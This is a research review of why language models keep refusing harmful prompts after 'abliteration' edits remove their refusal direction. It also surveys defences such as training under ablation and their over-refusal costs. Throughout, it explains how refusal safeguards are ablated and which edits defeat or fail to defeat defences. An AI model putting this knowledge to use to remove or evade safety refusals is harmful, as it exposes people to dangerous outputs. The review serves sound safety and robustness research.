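With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8).

Every direction in a refusal cone must behave like a refusal direction. Adding more of it must make the model more likely to refuse, and removing it must make the model answer harmful prompts without changing much on harmless ones. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models it tested, and checked them by sampling 256 directions from each. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest of the sampled directions had less effect, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones.

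The definition of the cone suggests that removing one direction doesn't leave the model refusing because of the others, since removing any one of them is supposed to be enough to stop the refusal.

A toy example shows how a cone of refusal directions could still produce a floor. Suppose a model refuses whenever its signals along two perpendicular directions add up to more than 4. A mildly harmful prompt produces signals of 3 and 3, so the model refuses. If an edit removes one direction, only 3 is left and the model answers. A blatantly harmful prompt produces 5 and 5, so 5 is left after the same edit and the model still refuses. An experimenter who tested only mild prompts would conclude that each direction controls refusal by itself. If real models work roughly like this, refusals should survive mainly on the prompts that produced the strongest signals before the edit. Refusals that survived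 mainly on prompts with ordinary signals would be evidence against this explanation.

Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms either. If r and v are perpendicular, then r·v = 0, and removing v from an activation x leaves its component along r unchanged:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

This is true only at the point where the removal happens. The amount that later layers add along r can depend on the component along v. Say the activation is (3, 4), and the next layer increases the second coordinate by however much the first exceeds 1. Without an edit, the second coordinate rises from 4 to 6. If the edit has set the first coordinate to zero, the second stays at 4.

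The Munich team saw this happen in real models. They found a second refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one, then tracked how strongly each was present in the activations for 128 harmful instructions. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

The team therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer. The team found several directions that roughly met this standard. Removing any one of them produced far more harmful answers than removing a random vector, although directions found later in the search had a smaller effect. The team concludes that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

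That conclusion seems a little strong. The search compared activations only at the last token of the prompt, so the directions could still interact elsewhere. The team also optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, and acknowledges that they may not capture fully distinct mechanisms. It measured removal by how often attacks succeeded, which doesn't show how many of the remaining answers were refusals.

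Young points out that one direction might be enough to control refusal even if refusal occupies several dimensions. In cited work on Llama-3-8B, one dominant direction governed refusal, while smaller perpendicular ones, such as one for role-play, only adjusted it. Young also cites better evidence that extra dimensions matter, from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. In that model, more varied refusal openings raised the number of dimensions and made removing a single direction less effective. Young did not measure the number of dimensions in the models whose floors the study reports.

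### A direction that mixes harm, refusal and topic

The usual estimate of the refusal direction picks up everything that differs between the harmful and the harmless prompts. Harmful prompts draw refusals, but they also describe harm and tend to be about different topics.

How much this matters depends on the angle between the estimated direction d and the direction f that the model actually uses to refuse. Let both have length one and a cosine similarity of c. If an activation consists of a refusal signal of strength s along f, removing d leaves a signal along f of

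f·(sf − d(d·sf)) = s(1 − c²)

About 10% of the signal remains if c is 0.95, 36% if it is 0.8 and 75% if it is 0.5. An estimate that looks close to the right direction can therefore leave much of the signal in place.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give the main evidence that harm and refusal are different signals. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply.

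The informative prompts are those a model gets wrong, by accepting a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the activations for these prompts looked more like those for refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones. At the end of the request, the activations mostly grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept still looked like other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse, so the same request looked like an accepted one.

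Subtracting average activations at each position gives a harm direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, activations for refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction, and activations for accepted requests averaged −0.14.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test, because a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that the directions do different things. They appended a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harm direction to its activations changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, but adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction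 produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, but it's less clear what the refusal direction represents. Subtracting it on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", even though the requests hadn't changed. The direction may partly control whether a reply starts negatively or affirmatively.

Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar test on newer models. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter repeat that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same strength.

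The harm and refusal signals also look more or less separate depending on where researchers measure them. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.16 between a harm direction taken at the end of the request and a refusal direction taken further on. A refusal direction taken from the model's reasoning had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction. When both directions came from the end of the request, the cosine was 0.977, mostly because nearly the same groups of prompts defined them.

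The edit probably leaves the harm signal in place in some models, so the important question for the floor is whether that signal can still cause a refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the refusals went away but the harm signal hardly changed. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, though the effect was much weaker in the other two models.

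However, those models still had their refusal directions, so the harm signal may have caused refusals through them. If so, removing the refusal direction would leave the harm signal in place but stop it from causing refusals. Adding the harm direction to an edited model would show whether the harm signal can cause refusals without the refusal direction.

Refusal also seems to depend on different things in different models. Reblitz-Richardson took matched pairs of requests, copied activations along 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions linked to moral content from one request into the other, and measured how much of the difference in the refusal signal transferred. The same procedure measured the model's moral judgment of the request.

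| Directions copied, OLMo-3-7B | Share of the refusal effect | Share of the judgment effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

In OLMo-3, copying a single harm direction transferred 33% of the refusal effect, about as much as copying the moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model's refusal depends on a narrow harm signal and not on most other moral content. This conclusion is tentative because the experiment used 42 pairs, and the interval for a related measure of the gap between refusal and judgment includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying moral content transferred 85% of the refusal effect and 79% of the judgment effect, while copying harm alone transferred 59% of the refusal effect.

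Differences in topic between harmful and harmless prompts may do more than add noise to the estimated refusal direction. If noise were their only effect, matching the topics should give a cleaner direction, but Young cites a study by Petrov in which topic-matched prompts gave no working direction. Matching might have removed something the model uses to refuse, or the remaining difference might have been too small to estimate well.

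### Parts of the direction that come back

An edit can also target the right direction but fail to remove all of it. This can happen in four of the eight larger models in Young's study, the two Gemmas and the two OLMos, because they rescale each block's output. The rescaling multiplies different coordinates by different factors, which can bring back some of the direction that the edit had removed.

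For example, suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an edited block outputs (−4, 3). The dot product is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so the output has no component along the refusal direction. If the next step doubles the second coordinate, the output becomes (−4, 6). The dot product is then −2.4 + 4.8 = 2.4, so the output has a component along the refusal direction again.

As a control, Young corrected one type of edit for this rescaling, which lowered residual refusal in these four models by 3 to 20 points. This is the most direct evidence for any of the causes, because Young measured the refusal rate itself. Each result comes from a single run, though, and by Young's estimates any one of the four drops could be run-to-run noise. All four rates fell, which would happen one time in 16 if the control had no effect and each rate was equally likely to rise or fall.

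Rescaling doesn't seem to explain most of the floor. After the type of edit that Young corrected, the four models with the rescaling step refused 38.6% of harmful prompts on average, and the four without it refused 7.2%. The correction lowered the average for the models with rescaling to 29.9%. So the part of the direction that rescaling restores accounts for about 9 of the 31 percentage points between the two groups. The rest could come from any other way Gemma and OLMo differ from Qwen and Mistral, including how their developers trained them. Models without the rescaling step, such as Qwen3.8-27B, also kept some refusals.

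### Later layers that make up for the loss

Self-repair is the tendency of later layers to compensate for a component that researchers have removed. Suppose a model refuses a request when its refusal score is above zero. One component contributes 8 to the score and the others contribute −2, for a total of 6. Removing that component should lower the score to −2, and the model should answer. If later layers compensate by adding 3, the score is 1 and the model still refuses.

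In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another layer partly compensated. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the probability of the most likely next token. These effects surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for why backups develop.

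*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found self-repair for individual attention heads, using ordinary text instead of selected facts. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head. Some of the repair came from a small set of neurons that erase what earlier components wrote. Removing one of those components leaves the neurons less to erase, so the output changes less than expected.

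Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think this is the general explanation, and that what looks like repair was there all along. They vary the strength λ of a component's signal, from 1 in the normal model, through 0 when the signal is gone, to −1 when the opposite signal replaces it. They then measure how much a later component supports the model's answer:

E(λ) = own + γλ

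Here "own" is the support that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is how strongly the later component responds to the signal. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which normally pushes against the signal. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, it opposes the answer by 1.0 in the normal model and supports it by 0.5 once the signal is gone. The component follows the same straight line throughout, though someone who measured only those two points might think it had switched on to repair the damage.

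Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 clearly responded to it, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at λ = 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They chose components whose weights were linked to words for true and false, so the share of counterweights may be very different elsewhere in a model.

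Either account could explain why refusals remain after an edit, but none of these experiments measured refusal. Young mentions self-repair as a possible reason for high floors but says the study did not measure it, so there is no evidence yet that it contributed to any of the floors reported there.

These results also may not carry over, because the studies removed particular layers, heads or neurons, and any later layer could then write the missing signal again. An edit that fully removes a direction from everything written to the residual stream prevents that, so later layers would have to compensate along some other direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing one refusal direction made a perpendicular one weaker in later layers, which is the opposite of compensation. But the team tracked only two directions, so later layers could still compensate along a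 third.

A fair test of self-repair would measure how much the later layers contribute to refusal before and after the edit, both on prompts that the edited model still refuses and on prompts that it now answers. If self-repair explains the remaining refusals, the contribution should increase more on the prompts that the model still refuses. If the contribution is the same before and after the edit, the later layers may still promote refusal, but they aren't compensating for the edit.

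### Refusal with many sources, or a second chance to refuse

Refusal might also survive because many parts of the model contribute to it. Reblitz-Richardson traced which attention heads in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct write the refusal signal at the token just before the reply. The most important head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' measured effect, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. The MLPs supplied about 38% of the total signal written at that token.

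But spreading a refusal signal across many parts of the model doesn't protect it if they all write along the same direction, because ablation removes everything written along that direction. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whose refusal signal is widely distributed, refusal fell from 25% to zero. The low baseline makes this a fairly easy test, but it shows that such a signal can disappear completely.

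By contrast, the larger Olmo-3.1 model in Young's study still refused 65% of harmful prompts after one edit. The two studies used different model sizes, prompts and edits, so we can't tell which difference explains the gap. Even so, we shouldn't assume that refusals are easy to remove from a whole model family just because they are easy to remove from one small member.

Reasoning models may also keep refusing because everything they write before the answer becomes input for the rest of the response. If an edited model writes that a request is illegal, that sentence may lead it to decline, even if the edit has removed the refusal direction from every activation.

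Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on GPT-OSS-20B show that reasoning text can change whether the model refuses. When text placed in its reasoning described harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all seven. Text arguing that requests were harmless changed six of ten refusals into answers, and five of ten in a repeat. These samples are tiny, with 95% Wilson intervals of 65% to 100% for the seven of seven and 31% to 83% for the six of ten.

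Reblitz-Richardson also checked whether the text affected refusal through the refusal direction. The activations did move along it, but they moved just as far along about one in five random directions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reasoning affects refusal through the refusal direction or by some other route. If it's another route, refusals that result from the reasoning could survive an edit that removes the direction.

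These experiments used an unedited GPT-OSS-20B, and the researcher supplied the text. They show that a written verdict can cause a refusal, but not that edited models write such verdicts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* offers a hint from ablation that the decision may form in more than one place. In one of its two models, but not the other, the floor depended heavily on where in the text the researchers had measured the direction.

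Reasoning can't explain the floors in Young's study, because Young switched it off for every model. For models that do reason, one could test this explanation by comparing the floor with reasoning on and off, and by checking whether the surviving refusals follow a verdict in the reasoning. If they are just as common without such a verdict, the explanation is probably wrong.

### What pretraining may leave behind

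A base model has been pretrained but not safety-tuned. If base models already have some tendency to decline harmful requests, safety tuning might add a new refusal mechanism without replacing the existing one. An edit that targets the new mechanism could then leave the existing one intact.

The OLMo developers publish checkpoints from throughout training, so Reblitz-Richardson could look for signs of this. Reblitz-Richardson compared the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the base model with the refusal direction in the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The cosine similarity was 0.155, with an interval from 0.147 to 0.162.

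The two directions are only weakly similar, though more than chance would predict. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.012, and random directions that follow the spread of the model's activations stayed below 0.070 in 95% of cases. Noisy estimates don't explain the low similarity, because estimates from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The similarity also didn't grow towards the end of pretraining, but stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints.

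Safety tuning also changes other directions in the model, which could lower the cosine for reasons unrelated to refusal. But the directions for moral content changed much less, with a cosine of 0.757 between the base and tuned models, compared with 0.155 for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that safety tuning builds most of the refusal mechanism from scratch.

If tuning builds most of the refusal mechanism, pretraining contributed little that could survive the edit, but nearly all of that contribution would survive. By the formula above, removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.155 with the direction from pretraining leaves 1 − 0.155², or 97.6%, of a signal along the latter. It is unclear whether that signal still makes the tuned model refuse anything. It may not be a refusal signal at all, since a base model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests without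 refusing either.

A base model might refuse some requests even if the cosine is low, since the cosine compares directions rather than answers. It might have learned to refuse from examples of chatbots doing so in its training text. These refusals would help to explain the floor only if the edited chat model refused the same prompts. If each model refused 12 of the same 100 prompts and the two sets were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of one or two prompts. An overlap of ten would be striking, but it wouldn't show that the refusals had the same cause, because both models might refuse the most blatant requests for different reasons.

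Pretraining can probably affect the floor when developers design it to. Young cites work on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the version trained with the full safety-pretraining recipe resisted the edit best. That is weak evidence about ordinary pretraining, which most of the models in Young's study probably had.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

Researchers have intervened on most of these mechanisms, but usually in unedited models or on tasks other than refusal. Such experiments show that a mechanism exists but don't establish that it causes refusals to remain after an edit. The table sorts the mechanisms by how directly the evidence connects them to the refusal floor.

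| Proposed cause | Connection to the floor | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the direction comes back | Shown by intervention | Young's control lowered residual refusal in all four models, with one run each |
| Refusal uses several directions | Correlated | In one small OLMo-2 model, refusal occupied more dimensions and removing one direction worked less well |
| The estimated direction mixes signals | Correlated | The floor depended on where researchers measured the direction in one reasoning model, but hardly at all in another |
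| Later layers compensate | Conjectured | Experiments on factual recall and true-or-false statements, none on refusal |
| The model refuses again while reasoning | Conjectured | Inserted text changed the refusals of an unedited model |
| Ordinary pretraining leaves some refusal | Conjectured | A weak resemblance between directions in OLMo-3-7B |

Even with better evidence, we may not be able to say what share of the floor each cause explains. In the toy model with a threshold of 4, a signal of 5 might remain after the edit, with 3 from a second direction and 2 from a part of the first direction that came back. Removing either part would bring the signal below the threshold and end the refusal, so each cause would appear to explain the whole refusal.

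## Training that makes refusal survive editing

If a proposed cause of residual refusal is real, training that strengthens it should raise the refusal floor. For example, if refusals survive because a model spreads its refusal signal over several directions, training that spreads the signal further should leave more refusals after the same edit. Several groups have tried this kind of training, mostly to make models resist editing, but their results also help test the proposed causes.

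### Safety data in pretraining

Agnihotri and colleagues compared versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that another group had trained on different mixtures of safety data. The mixtures combined up to four methods: filtering unsafe text out of the pretraining data, rephrasing unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, adding tags that mark text as harmful or safe, and adding dialogues in which the model refuses.

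They tested six such checkpoints and four ordinary chat models on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, running each model with and without an edit to its activations. ChatGPT-5, the judge that had best matched their human labels, labelled the 2,000 responses. The paper shows the counts only as bars, so the table gives the paper's descriptions of them instead of numbers.

| Safety data | Refusals of harmful prompts after the edit |
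|---|---|
| None (raw data) | Fell |
| Filtering | Fell |
| Filtering, rephrasing | Fell a lot, from the highest starting point |
| Filtering, rephrasing, refusals | Fell less |
| Filtering, rephrasing, tags | Changed little |
| All four | Changed least |

Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout, so the robust checkpoints weren't just refusing everything. The checkpoint with only filtering and rephrasing refused more harmful prompts than any other before the edit, but then lost many of those refusals. It is the clearest example of why a model shouldn't be judged by its baseline refusal rate.

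Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that rephrase-only and refusal-only training are both easy to neutralise. The six checkpoints support the first claim, if "rephrase-only" includes filtering, but they don't test the second directly because none had refusal dialogues as its only safety data. The checkpoint trained with refusal dialogues and no tags lost fewer refusals than the one trained on the same recipe without the dialogues, which suggests that refusal dialogues help when combined with other data. The ordinary SmolLM2 chat model is the closest to a refusal-only model, and its refusals dropped sharply, but it differs from the checkpoints in other ways.

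The differences between the better recipes may also be noise. If a model refuses 45 of 50 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate is 79% to 96%, and the paper reports no intervals. The checkpoint with all four ingredients has a later version number than the others (9 instead of 4), so its fine-tuning data may have changed along with the safety data.

### Whether Qwen3 resisted or the edit missed

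Among the ordinary chat models, Llama-3.3-70B lost the most refusals, GLM-4 lost some, and Qwen3-14B lost none. Either Qwen3-14B's refusal is robust, or the edit removed something that had little to do with refusal.

The paper's description of the edit gives a reason to suspect the second. Agnihotri and colleagues centred the harmful activations on their own average and the harmless activations on theirs, pooled the two groups, and removed the axis along which the pooled activations varied most. Centring each group separately removes the difference between the averages from the pooled data, and that difference is the usual refusal direction. For example, if two harmful prompts have activations (5, 0) and (5, 4) and two harmless ones have (1, 0) and (1, 4), both groups become (0, −2) and (0, 2) after centring. The main axis is then (0, 1), and removing it leaves the whole difference between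 the harmful and harmless prompts in place.

The edit did lower refusal in other models. The main axis in those models may have happened to overlap with refusal, or the code may differ from the description. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ablation removed most of the smaller Qwen3-8B's refusals, so Qwen3 models don't resist ablation in general. A weak edit therefore seems the more likely explanation for the 14B result, though the two studies used different prompts and model sizes.

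Adding the removed axis to the activations for harmless prompts would test whether it is a refusal direction. If Qwen3-14B doesn't refuse those prompts, the axis probably isn't one, and we can't infer anything about robustness from the unchanged refusal rate. The checkpoint with all four ingredients needs the same control, since its small drop in refusals could also come from removing the wrong axis.

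### Longer refusals with reasons

Most safety-tuned models refuse in a sentence or two of stock phrases. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that this uniformity concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o respond to 4,289 harmful prompts with longer refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for it. They then fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions, and tested the models on 550 other harmful questions.

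| Model | Ordinary version, before → after the edit | Trained on longer refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

Refusal rates fell by 78 to 80 percentage points in the ordinary models and by 3 to 9 in the trained ones. That agrees with the summary in Young's literature review, which gives drops of 70% to 80% for ordinary models and at most 10% for trained ones. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried many candidate directions for the edit and reported the one that lowered refusal most while keeping at least 70% of the responses coherent.

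However, the percentages measure how often the judge labelled responses safe, and the paper counts every safe response as a refusal. This matters more than usual here because the training teaches the model to open with a neutral overview. If the edit removed the explicit refusal but left the overview and the ethical reason, the response would be a deflection and would still count as a refusal. In the edited Llama model, 10.9% of responses were also incoherent. If the judge labelled all of those safe, only 81.8% of responses would be both coherent and safe, which is still about four times the ordinary model's rate.

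A second judge, Llama Guard, scored the three trained models at 90.4%, 94.6% and 89.3% after the edit. The paper reports that the two judges differ by at most 4 points, but the gap for the smallest model is 7.4 points. Llama Guard labels responses only as safe or unsafe, so its agreement with the first judge doesn't rule out deflections.

The experiment also didn't include a model fine-tuned on short refusals to the same 4,289 prompts, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the length and variety of the refusals and how much from extra safety training.

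Abu Shairah and colleagues offer some evidence that the training spread the refusal signal out. They measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit shrank this distance by 37.8% in the ordinary model and by only 13.4% in the model given this training.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector, however many dimensions the individual prompts occupy. Removing a direction whose cosine similarity with that vector is c leaves √(1 − c²) of the vector's length. If the edit changed nothing else, a 13.4% loss of length corresponds to a cosine of 0.50, and a 37.8% loss to 0.78. The measured floor would rise if the trained model had spread its refusal signal over more dimensions, but also if the edit had just removed a direction less aligned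 with the difference vector.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Developers can also train a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. The model then has to produce the refusal from whatever information remains.

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) removed the refusal direction while the model processed harmful prompts, in about half of the training steps. Adversarial training normally searches for the disturbance that best breaks the model, which takes a lot of computing. Removing the refusal direction replaces that search and takes less computing, so the whole method needs only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning.

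In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. They also began some training answers with harmful text, so that the model learned to break off and refuse.

Both groups compared their method with plain refusal training, which trains the model to refuse with its activations intact. The table gives attack success rates under ablation.

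| Study and model | Original | Plain refusal training | Training under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Xie, Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Xie, Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 36.9% |
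| Xie, Zhang and colleagues, Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Young's literature review gives a drop in attack success from 53% to 10% for the first method, which is accurate for Llama-3-8B. Its figure for the second, a reduction of about 95%, comes from the paper's abstract, but it covers six kinds of attack, including ablation, on four models. Averaging the attack success rates in the paper's main results gives a reduction of about 91%. Under ablation alone, the reduction was nearly complete for two models but only 59% for Llama-2-7B, and the paper gives no ablation result for Mistral.

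The two studies' numbers aren't comparable. For the same original Llama-3-8B, one reports 53.3% attack success and the other 92.5%, presumably because they used different prompts, judges and versions of the ablation. Neither gives a refusal floor, because neither reports a refusal rate after ablation.

In the few responses that Yu and colleagues show, their trained Llama-3-8B, once ablated, opened in the same chatty tone as the original and then declined. An evaluator who read only the first few words would have missed those refusals.

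Plain refusal training usually achieved little (Gemma-7B in the first study is an exception), which suggests that more practice at refusing isn't enough. The gains from training under ablation show that a model can learn to refuse without relying mainly on one direction. In Yu and colleagues' trained Llama-3-8B, ablation raised the share of harmful answers only from 7.6% to 10.4%.

How these models refuse is less clear. Refusal may now occupy more dimensions, but neither group counted them. Young cites a study in which adversarial safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model moved the refusal signal to another part of the network and left it low-dimensional. If training only moves the direction, a new estimate might well find it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues did estimate the direction afresh in each trained model, which makes their low numbers more convincing. Their Llama-2-7B result could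 still mean that most of that model's refusals depend on a single direction.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues tried a variant that re-estimates the refusal direction during training, as Yu and colleagues had done. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that ablated the direction still succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with the 10.4% Yu and colleagues had reported for their own version. Other training details differed, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it means users can't count on the method working.

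### What the training costs

A model can resist every edit by refusing every request, so a higher floor is of little use unless over-refusal stays low. Xie, Zhang and colleagues show this trade-off between resistance and over-refusal most clearly. They trained Llama-3-8B with different probabilities of removing the refusal direction and measured over-refusal on 200 harmless prompts that sound risky.

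| Probability of removal in training | Attack success under ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Nearly all the protection appears between 0.3 and 0.5, and over-refusal climbs quickly from there. The paper uses 0.5, but its main results give 0.2% attack success at that setting instead of 3.3%, and it doesn't explain the difference. At 0.5, over-refusal was 30.5% for Gemma-7B and 8.5% for Mistral-7B, compared with 20.0% and 33.0% after plain refusal training, so the new method led to less over-refusal on Mistral. The paper doesn't report over-refusal for the original models, so the training's total effect on it is unknown.

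Yu and colleagues found smaller drops in compliance. On held-out harmless prompts from XSTest, compliance hardly changed for Llama-3-8B (97.2% to 97.6%) or Gemma-7B (89.2% to 88.7%), and fell from 92.4% to 88.4% for Mistral-7B. But both groups trained on other XSTest prompts to prevent over-refusal, so the results may be better on this benchmark than on unfamiliar harmless requests.

Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. All three of their trained models refused 100% of the harmful questions before the edit, but a far too cautious model would also do that.

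The training did little harm to general knowledge in any of the three studies, never lowering scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by more than 1.3 points. Chat quality declined more. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of ten, Xie, Zhang and colleagues' training lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 6.89 to 5.94, though plain refusal training accounts for about two-thirds of that loss. Yu and colleagues' method lowered the same model's score by 0.26 points.

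In Abu Shairah and colleagues' study, the edit damaged the trained models more than the ordinary ones. The ordinary models stayed fully coherent, but none of the trained ones did. The trained Llama's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, while the ordinary Llama's fell by only 0.7 points. Developers may welcome this, since an edited model that works badly is less useful for harm. However, the unequal damage also makes the refusal floors harder to compare, and applying the same divergence cap to both versions would be fairer.

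Newer defences change the weights directly. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a separate correction that removes an over-refusal direction from the weights, to restore answers to harmless requests. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) tries to make the refusal direction harder to extract. The method raised refusal after the edit by only 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B. On Gemma-2-9B it raised refusal by 14.70 points and reduced capability more, but the rate of harmful output stayed about the same, so the higher floor didn't make the edited model safer. The extra refusals presumably replaced answers that weren't harmful.

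### The dispute over durability

Safeguards claimed to be durable often fail once someone changes the attack. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examine several safeguards against harmful fine-tuning and warn against relying too heavily on the current methods. Young extends the warning to defences against abliteration.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents a training method that withstood the attacks its researchers tried, and concludes that progress on tamper resistance is tractable. Its later critics are less hopeful, but the two positions are closer than they sound. A safeguard that makes tampering slower or more expensive is worth having even if a determined attacker eventually gets through, though it doesn't justify treating a released model as permanently safe.

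Some researchers have responded by improving the tests. *TamperTest* tracks a model's behaviour throughout an attempt to fine-tune its safety away, instead of only before and after. This can reveal that one model stayed safe much longer than another, even if both end up equally unsafe. A similar approach would suit the refusal floor, because plotting residual refusal against the divergence cap would show how much damage a model takes before it stops refusing, which a single value can't.

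Another response is to depend less on refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) claims that filtering the pretraining data makes a model's safeguards resistant to tampering. A model that never learned how to do something dangerous can't explain it well, even if an edit reduces its refusal floor to zero. A floor of zero would then make the model look more dangerous than it is.

### Why one high floor doesn't carry over

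*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can tamper with it in ways that take less effort. Young cites tests that support this, in which abliteration still worked 79% to 98% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B models trained to resist harmful fine-tuning, compared with 99% on the undefended model.

Even two versions of the same ablation can give very different results. Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested circuit breakers, a rival defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful activations. On Llama-3-8B, attack success was 1.2% under one version of the ablation and 48.0% under the other. On Llama-2-7B the order was reversed, with 66.0% under the first and 7.9% under the second. The choice of version therefore determined which model looked well protected and which looked poorly protected.

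A measured floor is only an upper bound on the lowest refusal rate that editing can reach, so training against one edit can raise the refusal rate under that edit without raising the lowest reachable rate. Testing a defence only with the edit it was trained against can therefore overstate how well it resists other edits.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested more broadly than the other two groups. They tried five ways of constructing the refusal direction against their trained Llama-3-8B, and attack success never exceeded 1.3%. This is good evidence that the model resists edits that remove a direction, but little evidence about other kinds of edits, and they explicitly leave fine-tuning out of scope. Young notes that defences built around how the direction is estimated may lose their value if refusal can be removed without estimating one.
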